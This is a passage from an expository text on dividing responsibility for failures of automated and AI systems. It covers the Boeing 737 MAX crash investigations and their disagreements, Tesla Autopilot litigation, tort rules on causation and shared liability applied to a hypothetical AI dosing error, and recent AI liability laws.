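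A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why investigators shouldn't assume that a driver is being blamed for the machine's failure. A Tesla hit a house at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that data from the car showed he had turned it on but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

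If that holds up, the driver's role in the crash went beyond Vasquez's failure to catch the software's mistake. But the NTSB's report was preliminary, and pedal data alone can't explain why he pressed the accelerator. NHTSA is investigating the crash separately (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

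## When inquiries disagree: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. The Tempe crash led to one safety investigation, but many more bodies examined the causes of these crashes: safety investigators from Indonesia, Ethiopia, the United States and France, an international panel of regulators, a congressional committee and federal prosecutors. The investigators agreed that Boeing software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed both aircraft toward the ground, but they disagreed about what else had contributed to the crashes.

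### One sensor and three seconds

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to lower the nose.

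Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single false reading could push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with switches on the control column (electric trim), but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them. To stop it completely, they had to cut power to the stabilizer with two other switches and then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

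Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabilizer up to 0.6 degrees per activation, out of a maximum of 4.2. After flight tests, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations could then move the stabilizer to its maximum, compared with about seven under the old limit. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), found that Boeing had not updated the stabilizer's safety assessment after this change.

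Boeing rated an unintended activation as "Major," a less serious category than "Hazardous" or "Catastrophic." It based the rating on an untested assumption that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, by pulling back on the column and then trimming. Because of the rating, Boeing did not have to do two more rigorous analyses, which would have been one of the best chances to test that assumption. At least one of them could also have exposed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

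In its simulator tests, Boeing never let MCAS run to its new limit. It also never considered repeated activations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing's optimistic assumptions about pilots followed guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off West Java on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft's problems had begun three days earlier, when warnings about speed and altitude appeared on the captain's display. On October 28 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The new sensor fixed the original fault but was misaligned by about 21 degrees.

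An American repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had worked on that sensor in 2017 and tested it with a substitute instrument for which it had no written instructions. One switch in the wrong position could have hidden the error. The FAA had accepted the instrument without noticing that the instructions were missing. Boeing later showed that a proper installation test would have caught the error, but the engineer in Denpasar hadn't recorded his test values, so KNKT couldn't tell whether he had done the test properly.

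The next flight, to Jakarta, almost ended as Flight 610 did. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from takeoff to landing, and MCAS activated 12 times before the crew cut the stabilizer's power, which took them about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Boeing had allowed three seconds for pilots to start countering each push. The two times aren't directly comparable, but the longer one shows how long a crew could struggle before finding the lasting remedy. This crew also had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who told them that the aircraft was diving.

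The captain continued to Jakarta. Boeing had records of 27 stall warnings during or shortly after takeoff in 737s since 2001, and only five of those crews, including his, had flown on to their destination. He reported three warning messages in the maintenance log but not the stall warning or the runaway stabilizer. The airline received a safety report after office hours and left it until the next working day, by which time the aircraft had crashed.

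Another safeguard, an alert telling pilots that the two sensors disagreed, wasn't working, and no one at Lion Air knew. Boeing intended every MAX to have the alert, but a subcontractor's software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which Lion Air hadn't. Boeing found the mistake after the MAX entered service, decided it wasn't a safety problem and left the repair for a later update.

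On Flight 610, the captain used enough trim to keep control for several minutes, then handed over control to the first officer without explaining the difficulty. The first officer trimmed too little. He had also taken about four minutes to find the right checklist, and his training records noted similar weaknesses. An air traffic controller gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem. The crew never declared an emergency, which would have given them priority.

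### Nine factors in order of time

KNKT listed nine contributing factors and didn't name a probable cause. It defined a contributing factor almost as ICAO does, as something without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe. The last column below is inferred from KNKT's findings.

| | Contributing factor | Who was mainly behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The design and certification relied on wrong assumptions about pilots' responses, though these followed industry guidelines | Boeing and FAA |
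| 2 | Those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the combined cockpit warnings, made a single sensor seem acceptable | Boeing and FAA |
| 3 | MCAS relied on one sensor, so a false reading could trigger it | Boeing |
| 4 | Manuals and training lacked guidance on MCAS and on detailed use of trim | Boeing, with the FAA's agreement |
| 5 | The alert for disagreeing sensors didn't work | Boeing and its subcontractor |
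| 6 | The replacement sensor left the repair shop miscalibrated | Xtra Aerospace |
| 7 | Investigators couldn't confirm a proper installation test, and nobody caught the miscalibration | Lion Air's maintenance company |
| 8 | The log omitted the continuous stall warning and the emergency procedure the previous crew had used | Previous Lion Air crew |
| 9 | The crew couldn't manage the alerts, MCAS and radio calls together, partly because of weaknesses already seen in training | Crew, Lion Air and air traffic control |

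The factors are in chronological order, "not to show the degree of contribution." Boeing's design is listed first because it happened first, but a reader who misses that explanation could easily mistake the list for a ranking.

Nurcahyo Utomo, who led the investigation, told reporters that the crash might not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent. That claim is stronger than the definition requires, and the evidence for it varies by factor. The sixth factor passes the but-for test because a correctly calibrated sensor would not have triggered MCAS. The fifth probably does too, because the previous crew would most likely have logged the alert, and the repair procedure for it would have led engineers to the sensor.

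The case for the fourth factor is weaker, since the previous crew survived without training on MCAS. The seventh is only a possible fault, which investigators couldn't rule out.

The number of entries for each organization means little, because the first three describe stages of one decision. The list also omits the FAA's weak oversight, which KNKT criticized in its findings, and the missing maintenance records. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

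Still, KNKT avoided the main weakness of the RAF board's list by addressing recommendations to seven named organizations, including Indonesia's own aviation regulator and air traffic service. It couldn't force Boeing to act, but Boeing was already redesigning MCAS. The new version compares readings from both sensors, stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle is too high.

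### Ethiopian 302

That redesign came too late to prevent the second crash. In November 2018, Boeing in a bulletin to airlines and the FAA in an emergency directive told pilots to use an existing procedure to stop an unwanted nose-down push. An FAA analysis that December, which the congressional inquiry later made public, estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

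Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Shortly after liftoff the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes the six minutes that followed:

1. A false stall warning shook the captain's control column. He tried three times to engage the autopilot and succeeded on the third, but it soon disconnected. The false reading also kept the engines at takeoff power.
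2. When the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain pulled back hard but trimmed only briefly.
3. MCAS activated again. He trimmed for longer, and the first officer then cut the stabilizer's power, with the nose still trimmed too low.
4. The crew couldn't trim by hand, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.
5. They apparently restored the stabilizer's power, because the recorder shows two brief uses of electric trim. MCAS then pushed the nose down a final time, and the crash killed all 157 people aboard.

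### Three accounts of one flight

*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), is the official Ethiopian account of the crash. The NTSB took part in the investigation because Boeing is American, and its French counterpart, BEA, took part because the Ethiopians had asked it to recover the flight recorders' data. Both agencies objected to the report.

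| | Ethiopia (EAIB) | United States (NTSB) | France (BEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | MCAS, acting on a false sensor reading | MCAS, together with the crew's inadequate trimming and control of thrust | MCAS, with a role for the crew's actions and poor coordination |
| Contributing factors | Ten, all concerning MCAS and Boeing's design, analysis, training or advice | The airline's failure to prepare its crews, and an object hitting the sensor | Five more, four about the crew and one about the airline |
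| Damage to the sensor | Possibly a production defect | An object, probably a bird | An object, most likely a bird |

BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists four factors about the crew: they skipped two emergency procedures, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, trimmed too little, and didn't reduce thrust. The fifth factor is that the airline sent Boeing's advice about MCAS to pilots through an electronic document system, which couldn't show whether they had understood it.

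BEA also complained that the Ethiopian report didn't properly analyze why the pilots acted as they did. This is only partly fair, because the long extracts in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* include several explanations. For example, Boeing's bulletin described a sensor failure "during manual flight only," which may have led the captain to think the autopilot would solve the problem. Training for stalls had always started with the autopilot on. The captain's first, two-second use of trim was about as long as pilots normally need.

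The Ethiopian investigators had therefore noticed most of the same errors, and called the attempts to engage the autopilot inconsistent with the correct procedure. But they treated the errors as effects of Boeing's design and left them off the list of factors. An error can be a factor even if something else explains it, as the NTSB's treatment of Vasquez shows.

The bureau's tenth contributing factor is Boeing's failure to answer safety questions that Ethiopian Airlines had raised after the Lion Air crash. But the bureau also recommended that the airline develop procedures for following up such questions promptly, which suggests that the airline could have pressed Boeing harder for answers.

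Even the cockpit recording is open to interpretation. The transcript translates something the captain said in a mixture of languages as "Do it like this," but the report's analysis seems to quote the same words as an order to "cut it." Which version is right determines whether the captain or the first officer thought of the cutout switches first. If it was the first officer, as the transcript implies, he was less passive than BEA suggested.

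The dispute over the sensor is easier to judge. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that the Ethiopians suspected "production quality defects," while the NTSB found no evidence of any. The sensor's manufacturer concluded from wind tunnel tests and modeling that something had hit the vane. The manufacturer had an obvious interest in that answer, but the sudden jump in the sensor's reading fits an impact well. About three months earlier, an eagle had disabled an engine on another aircraft leaving the same airport.

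The NTSB added that the Ethiopian investigators hadn't searched for bird remains where the sensor failed, so direct evidence may have been lost. The cause of the sensor's failure doesn't affect the case against MCAS, which should have tolerated the loss of one sensor for any reason. It does affect who should fix the problem, because the supplier would have to deal with a production defect and the airport with a bird strike.

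### The right to append a dissent

ICAO's Annex 13 requires the country leading an investigation to send its draft report to the other participating countries for comment. If comments arrive within 60 days, the lead country must either amend the report to include their substance or, if the commenting country wishes, append them. A participating country can't veto a finding it disputes, but it can have its objection published with the report.

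The rule works well only if the country leading the investigation follows it. The NTSB and BEA began commenting on a draft in January 2021 and, when the changes didn't satisfy them, asked for their comments to be appended. EAIB published its report in December 2022 without appending them. The report included a link to a French document, but not the version BEA had finally asked EAIB to append.

The NTSB (2022) then took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing its comments itself, and BEA did the same a week later. The NTSB (2023) added a second set in January, after reading the final report. Readers of the Ethiopian report alone can therefore miss the American objections. By contrast, KNKT appended Lion Air's comments to its report, although it had criticized the airline, among others.

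### Two inquiries into the certification

Two other inquiries focused on how the MAX was approved. In April 2019 the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The experts examined the certification of the flight control system, including pilot training. They weren't investigating either crash, so they had no reason to rank the crews' errors against Boeing's.

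Much of the inquiries' work concerned a system, in place since 2009, under which the FAA let Boeing choose employees to do some of the certification on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel reported in October 2019 that information about the flight-control software MCAS had been scattered across Boeing's documents, so FAA staff never assessed it as a complete system. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the delegated work.

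The US House transportation committee's majority staff reached harsher conclusions in September 2020. They blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight." Internal documents they obtained showed that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX.

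These documents change the meaning of KNKT's first and fourth factors. In the Indonesian report, Boeing's assumption about pilots looks like an honest mistake that followed industry guidelines. The congressional staff found that Boeing had evidence against the assumption and a financial reason to keep training short. The staff worked for one party and wrote in accusatory language, but the documents are good evidence regardless of who published them.

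### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two of the company's technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed, by concealing that MCAS could now operate at low speeds. The charge did not concern Boeing's choice to have MCAS rely on a single sensor.

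Boeing admitted the facts and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop the charge after three years if the company kept its promises. The agreement was worth about $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million fine, $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion, about 70 percent of the total, for Boeing's airline customers. The department said that senior managers had not facilitated the misconduct, a much narrower view of responsibility than the congressional staff had taken.

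Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the only person to stand trial. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and said that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed too.

Different offices within the FAA knew different things about MCAS, so an investigator would be wrong to write only that "the FAA knew" or "the FAA didn't know." KNKT found that Boeing had briefed the FAA's flight-test staff about the wider use of MCAS and had sent the agency an updated description. But the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change, and according to prosecutors, its training group did not.

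In October 2022 the federal judge overseeing Boeing's case ruled that the passengers were legally victims of its crime, because they would not have died without the conspiracy. He reasoned that an honest account would have led to better training, which would have enabled the pilots to respond properly. KNKT claimed more cautiously that knowing about MCAS would have increased the crew's chances. The two findings are compatible, but the judge's requires much stronger evidence about what the pilots would have done.

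In 2024 prosecutors said that Boeing had breached the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the Justice Department made a new agreement with Boeing and asked the judge to dismiss the case. Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that he did so that November while making clear that he disagreed. Wicho thought that Boeing had probably escaped trial for good.

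The new agreement included $444.5 million for the victims' families. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026), payments were about to begin in September 2026. An equal split would come to about $1.3 million for each of the 346 people who died.

### The civil claims

Most families settled with Boeing out of court. In the Ethiopian cases, Boeing accepted sole liability in 2021 and declared that neither the pilots nor the airline was at fault. In return, the families gave up claims for punitive damages. Because Boeing had accepted liability, later juries decided only how much it owed. The first, in November 2025, awarded about $28 million to the family of one passenger. In 2026, a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

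AviationPros calls Boeing's declaration "a legal fiction," given what the NTSB and BEA found about the crew. A company can reasonably agree to pay in full even if it was not the only cause, and Boeing had good reasons to avoid a trial over its conduct, so its statement that nobody else was at fault is weak evidence about what happened on the flight deck.

### Why the findings differ

Differences in evidence explain only a little of the disagreement between the inquiries. The EAIB, NTSB and BEA worked from the same recorders and, except on the damaged sensor, largely agreed on what the aircraft and its pilots had done. But Boeing's internal documents gave the congressional staff a much better view of the company's motives than the crash investigators had.

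The inquiries' mandates explain more of the disagreement. The international panel wasn't asked about the crews, the prosecutors had to establish a crime, and the civil juries considered only damages, so their silence about other faults doesn't mean they examined and dismissed them. Mandates can't explain disagreements among the three safety agencies, because all three worked under Annex 13.

The definition of a cause also explains little of the dispute between EAIB and the NTSB. Under ICAO's definition, poor trimming was a contributing factor because better trimming would clearly have improved the Ethiopian crew's chances. EAIB could leave it out only if the crew had no real chance. EAIB called MCAS's activation "unrecoverable," whereas the NTSB concluded that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time.

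They may have been describing different moments. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, told the Seattle Times that the aircraft's excessive speed had "basically precluded any recovery." Before then, proper use of trim and thrust would probably have saved the flight. The Ethiopian tests described by AeroInside also suggest that the crew had little chance by the later stage, but EAIB didn't blame the speed. Turning the trim wheel by hand was extremely difficult at both 340 and 220 knots, and the crew would have needed about 40 turns. EAIB attributed the stiffness to the load on the stabilizer while the captain pulled on the control column to keep the nose up.

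In September 2019, the NTSB questioned Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, particularly when several alarms sound together. Its later position that a crew could have recovered is compatible with this, because it doesn't mean Boeing should have expected a crew to do so. But readers who see only the later position could easily think the agency had shifted the blame to the crew.

Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died on the flight, argued that the American and French comments raised secondary causes to the level of the main one. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, answered that an inquiry can't improve safety if it leaves out the crew and the airline. Guzzetti has the better argument for including these factors, though de Luis makes a good case for ranking them below the main cause.

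National interest probably explains some of what EAIB left out. The bureau answers to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and the state owns the airline. The transport minister presented the findings herself, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022). The NTSB had a possible bias too, because it comes from the manufacturer's country. But France's BEA had little reason to protect Boeing, whose main rival, Airbus, is based in France, so its agreement with the NTSB makes the criticism of the crew more credible.

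A country's investigators can resist such pressure, as Indonesia's KNKT did when it criticized Lion Air, the airline's maintenance company and Indonesian air traffic control as well as Boeing and the FAA. KNKT had one advantage over the Ethiopian investigators, because Lion Air is privately owned.

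## Dividing legal liability among several parties

By accepting sole liability for the Ethiopian crash, Boeing spared juries the job of dividing the loss. Companies seldom volunteer to pay for one another's mistakes, so a civil court usually has to work through four questions:

1. Did the defendant owe the injured person a duty of care, and did it breach that duty?
2. Did the breach in fact cause the harm?
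3. Did someone else's later act break the chain between the two?
4. How much of the loss should each liable party bear?

An organization can escape liability at any of the first three steps, even if a safety investigation has listed it among the causes.

In the hospital example, Hospital D owed the child a duty of care, and its pharmacist breached it by approving a dose without reading the screen. Company B never dealt with the child, but anyone who builds a dosing model can foresee that a wrong dose will hurt a patient. Whether Company B breached its duty depends on what a reasonably careful developer would have done. A rule that rejects implausible weights takes little work to write, so leaving it out would be hard to defend.

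The family could also claim that the product was defective. The court would then ask whether the product was unreasonably dangerous, and Company B could lose even if its programmers had been careful.

### When either fault was enough

Courts normally begin with the but-for test, under which a fault counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The wrong unit and the missing weight check both pass this test, but the hidden warning and the unread screen fail it because correcting either one alone would not have prevented the harm. Judges have long been unwilling to let two wrongdoers escape liability for that reason. In a 1920 case, a fire from a railway engine had merged with another fire before burning the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's supreme court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

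The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, has a more precise rule. Two acts are both causes if each would have been a but-for cause without the other. The hidden warning and the pharmacist's habit meet this condition, so Company C and Hospital D are both causes, as they are under Wright's NESS test.

Company C still has a good reply, because the hidden warning and the unread screen are both omissions, unlike the two fires, and some courts treat omissions differently. In *Saunders System v. Adams*, an Alabama case from 1928, a rental company had supplied a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian. The state's supreme court held that the brakes were not a cause if the driver had never tried to use them. Manufacturers similarly argue that a better warning can't help a customer who doesn't read warnings. The family's best answer would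 be evidence that the pharmacist had stopped reading Company C's screen because it so rarely showed anything useful.

### When nobody can prove whose fault it was

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The usual rule required him to show that a particular hunter had more likely than not caused the injury, and the odds were about even, so neither would have been liable. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for all of it.

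Suppose Company C's product sends each request to one of two developers' AI models, and nobody records which one answered. If both developers carelessly let their models accept implausible weights, a court that followed *Summers* could hold both liable unless one of them proved that its model hadn't handled the request. A developer that had kept complete logs could have used them to prove this.

The rule depends, though, on both hunters having been careless and both being in court. If only one of the two models had the defect, the family would still have to prove that the defective model was the one that answered.

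The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Medical experts couldn't establish which employer's fibers had started the disease. The judges held that each employer was liable because it had materially increased the risk. This test is close to ICAO's definition of a contributing factor.

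A fairly close AI parallel would be a patient who received excessive doses at three hospitals, each using a carelessly built dosing model, and then developed a disease that any of the overdoses could have triggered. The original hospital example fits much less well because its four faults worked in different ways. English judges have kept the exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby went blind after a hospital gave him too much oxygen, but several other conditions could also have caused the blindness. The House of Lords held that adding another risk was not enough to make the hospital liable.

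In 2006 the judges also reconsidered making each employer pay in full, and decided that an employer in such a case should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma a few months later, but the proportionate rule still applies to other cases within the exception.

In *Summers* and *Fairchild*, nobody could have obtained the missing evidence. When an AI system fails, the evidence may be missing only because a company deleted its logs or won't release them. Ordering disclosure, or penalizing a company that destroyed records, would usually be better than relaxing the test of causation for everyone.

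### When a later act breaks the chain

A defendant can admit that it contributed to the harm and still argue that somebody else's later act relieves it of liability. The usual test is whether that act was foreseeable. Warnings exist because people make mistakes, so Company B would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an inattentive pharmacist. If the pharmacist had deliberately ordered a lethal dose, that act would probably have relieved Company B of liability.

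This test makes automation complacency important in court. Investigators have documented it so often that a company can hardly call it unforeseeable.

### Who pays for the insolvent company?

Suppose all four organizations are liable for a loss of $1,000,000, and a jury assigns 30 percent each to Companies A and B, 25 percent to Company C and 15 percent to Hospital D. These shares differ from the Shapley shares because jurors consider how badly each party behaved as well as its causal role. Company A is insolvent and pays nothing, so someone else has to bear its $300,000.

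Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The family collects $700,000 and bears the rest of the loss itself.

Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole sum from any one of the liable parties. If the family chooses Hospital D, the hospital pays $1,000,000 and then claims contribution from the others. It recovers $300,000 from Company B and $250,000 from Company C, so it bears $450,000, three times its own share.

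Some places use a third rule, reallocation, which divides the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Their shares add up to 70 percent, so Company B covers 30/70 of the missing $300,000, Company C 25/70 and Hospital D 15/70.

| Who bears the loss | Several | Joint and several (family collects from D) | Reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
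| Company B | $300,000 | $300,000 | $428,600 |
| Company C | $250,000 | $250,000 | $357,100 |
| Hospital D | $150,000 | $450,000 | $214,300 |

If the family had collected from Company B under joint and several liability, Company B would have borne $600,000 and Hospital D $150,000. The family's choice of whom to pursue therefore moves $300,000 from one organization to another, though it has nothing to do with fault. Reallocation avoids this and protects the family, so it is probably the fairest of the three rules. The main objection is that it makes careful record keepers with good insurance pay for a stranger's bankruptcy. But under several liability, the family pays for it despite having done nothing wrong.

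Many American states mix these rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and several liability to non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the family's loss were economic, the family would recover all of that plus 70 percent of the remaining $400,000, or $880,000 in total.

Other states impose joint liability only on a defendant whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold, often 50 percent. None of the four organizations would reach it. The more companies contribute to an AI product, the smaller each one's share is likely to be, so such a threshold could leave more victims of AI failures without full compensation.

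Each percentage point in this example is worth $10,000. That is a lot of money to depend on a jury's percentages, since the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment were much better at ranking the parties than at assigning percentages to them.

### Contracts that shift the loss

Companies often agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. These agreements generally don't bind a victim's family, but they can change who finally bears the loss.

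Contracts often cap liability. Suppose Company C's contract limits what it owes Hospital D to $50,000, and the limit covers contribution claims. If the family collects everything from Hospital D, the hospital recovers $300,000 from Company B but only $50,000 from Company C, so it bears $650,000 even though the jury put its share at 15 percent.

Another is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If Company C had promised to indemnify Company B, then under reallocation Company C would bear both companies' shares, about $785,700. But if Company C ran out of money, the indemnity would not protect Company B, which would still owe the family.

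Indemnity contracts can shift who pays and are usually confidential, so the percentages published in a verdict can be a poor guide to who paid. These contracts may also affect safety, because a developer with a generous indemnity has less financial reason to add a weight check, even when it could do so more cheaply than anyone else.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on the phone with an airline to book a flight, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025). He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

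According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning and didn't brake. Autopilot normally limited the car to 45 mph on such a road, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. The parties disagreed about whether pressing it had also disabled the automatic braking.

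Benavides' estate and Angulo argued that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could use it on roads outside the intended use described in Tesla's own manual, it did too little to keep them attentive, and it failed to warn McGee or stop for the SUV.

The dispute over attention shows how difficult it can be to prove factual cause. Autopilot shut itself off after repeated warnings to an inattentive driver, which Tesla called a "strikeout," but the driver could restore it by putting the car in park and then back in drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. On the day of the crash, he had already had one and was one warning away from another. The plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, said a one-week ban after a strikeout would probably have prevented the crash, either because Autopilot would have been off or because McGee would have been more careful to avoid losing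 it.

Tesla called this speculation, arguing that McGee could have dropped his phone in any car and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Moore relied partly on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which are weak evidence. But Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear him, because an expert needs reliable reasons but doesn't have to be certain. She also noted that Tesla had since introduced a one-week suspension, which made it harder for the company to argue that suspensions don't affect behavior.

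Tesla's main argument concerned the third question, whether a later act broke the chain of causation. It said McGee was the only legal cause of the crash, and his own statements supported this. He had told the police that he looked down and ran the stop sign, and he later agreed that nothing had prevented him from stopping. Bloom rejected the argument before trial because an injury can have several legal causes and there was evidence that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent. If the design encouraged his inattention, that inattention was foreseeable.

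Tesla also argued that better warnings wouldn't have changed what McGee did, because he hadn't read the existing ones. Company C would make the same argument about its hidden warning. The plaintiffs' failure-to-warn claim against Tesla still went to the jury.

### How the jury split the loss

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that the jury awarded $59 million to Benavides' parents and $70 million to Angulo, $129 million in all. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

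Florida largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006, so Tesla owed only its 33 percent of the $129 million in compensatory damages, about $42.6 million. That total consists of Tesla's shares of two awards, $19.5 million and $23.1 million, which *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports as the full awards. McGee's share was about $86.4 million, but he had settled separately for an undisclosed sum, so the public can't tell how much of that the plaintiffs received.

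Punitive damages don't follow the jury's percentages of fault. With punitive damages included, Tesla owed about $243 million of the $329 million total, or 74 percent, although the jury had found it only one-third responsible. The headline figure alone is therefore very misleading about how the jury divided the blame.

The split also affects how large the punitive award can be. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the cap would be $387 million, well above the award. But Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that only its own share of those damages should count, which would lower the cap to about $128 million. Under that reading, the more fault a jury assigned to the driver, the less it could punish the manufacturer for the same conduct.

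Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

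Business groups have also taken Tesla's side. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features, because a reckless driver can misuse any of them. It adds that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane would brake more often for false alarms, and the car behind might hit it. Uber gave a similar reason for delaying its emergency braking.

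That is a good argument against the plaintiffs' braking theory, especially if no car sold in 2019 would have stopped, as Tesla says. It is less convincing against the other two. The plaintiffs' experts said that General Motors already kept drivers from using its system on unsuitable roads. Tesla replied that the GM system needed stricter limits because it allowed hands-free driving, but this doesn't explain why Tesla's software couldn't enforce the limits in its manual.

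A jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in that case had been drinking, Marquette Law School notes. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders with no control over the car, so the jury in their case could blame the driver without eliminating their claim.

### Blaming the AI itself

Tesla blamed a person, but a company might also try to blame its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

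Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the hospital example, the law applies to Company B, Hospital D, and Company C if it modified the model.

The law doesn't change the other defenses, so a defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Company B could therefore blame Company A's wrong unit, but it couldn't claim that its model had made an independent decision for which nobody was responsible. The family would still have to prove its case, and the jury would still have to divide the loss. The law's main benefit is probably that it keeps "the AI" off the list of parties who share the blame, so jurors don't have to reassign its share as they did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

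### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further for defective products. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into their national laws. Older products generally remain under rules from 1985. The table shows how the main rules would affect the hospital example if it happened in the EU.

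| Rule | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Software, including AI, is a product | The family can make a claim over the model and the interface without a faulty physical device |
| The maker of a component is liable if the component made the product defective | The family can sue both Company B and Company C |
| A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible | Company C may have to reveal how its interface hid the warning |
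| A court presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't disclose that evidence | Company C can't benefit from withholding its records |
| Liable companies owe the whole sum jointly and severally | With Company A insolvent, the family can still collect everything from Company B or Company C |
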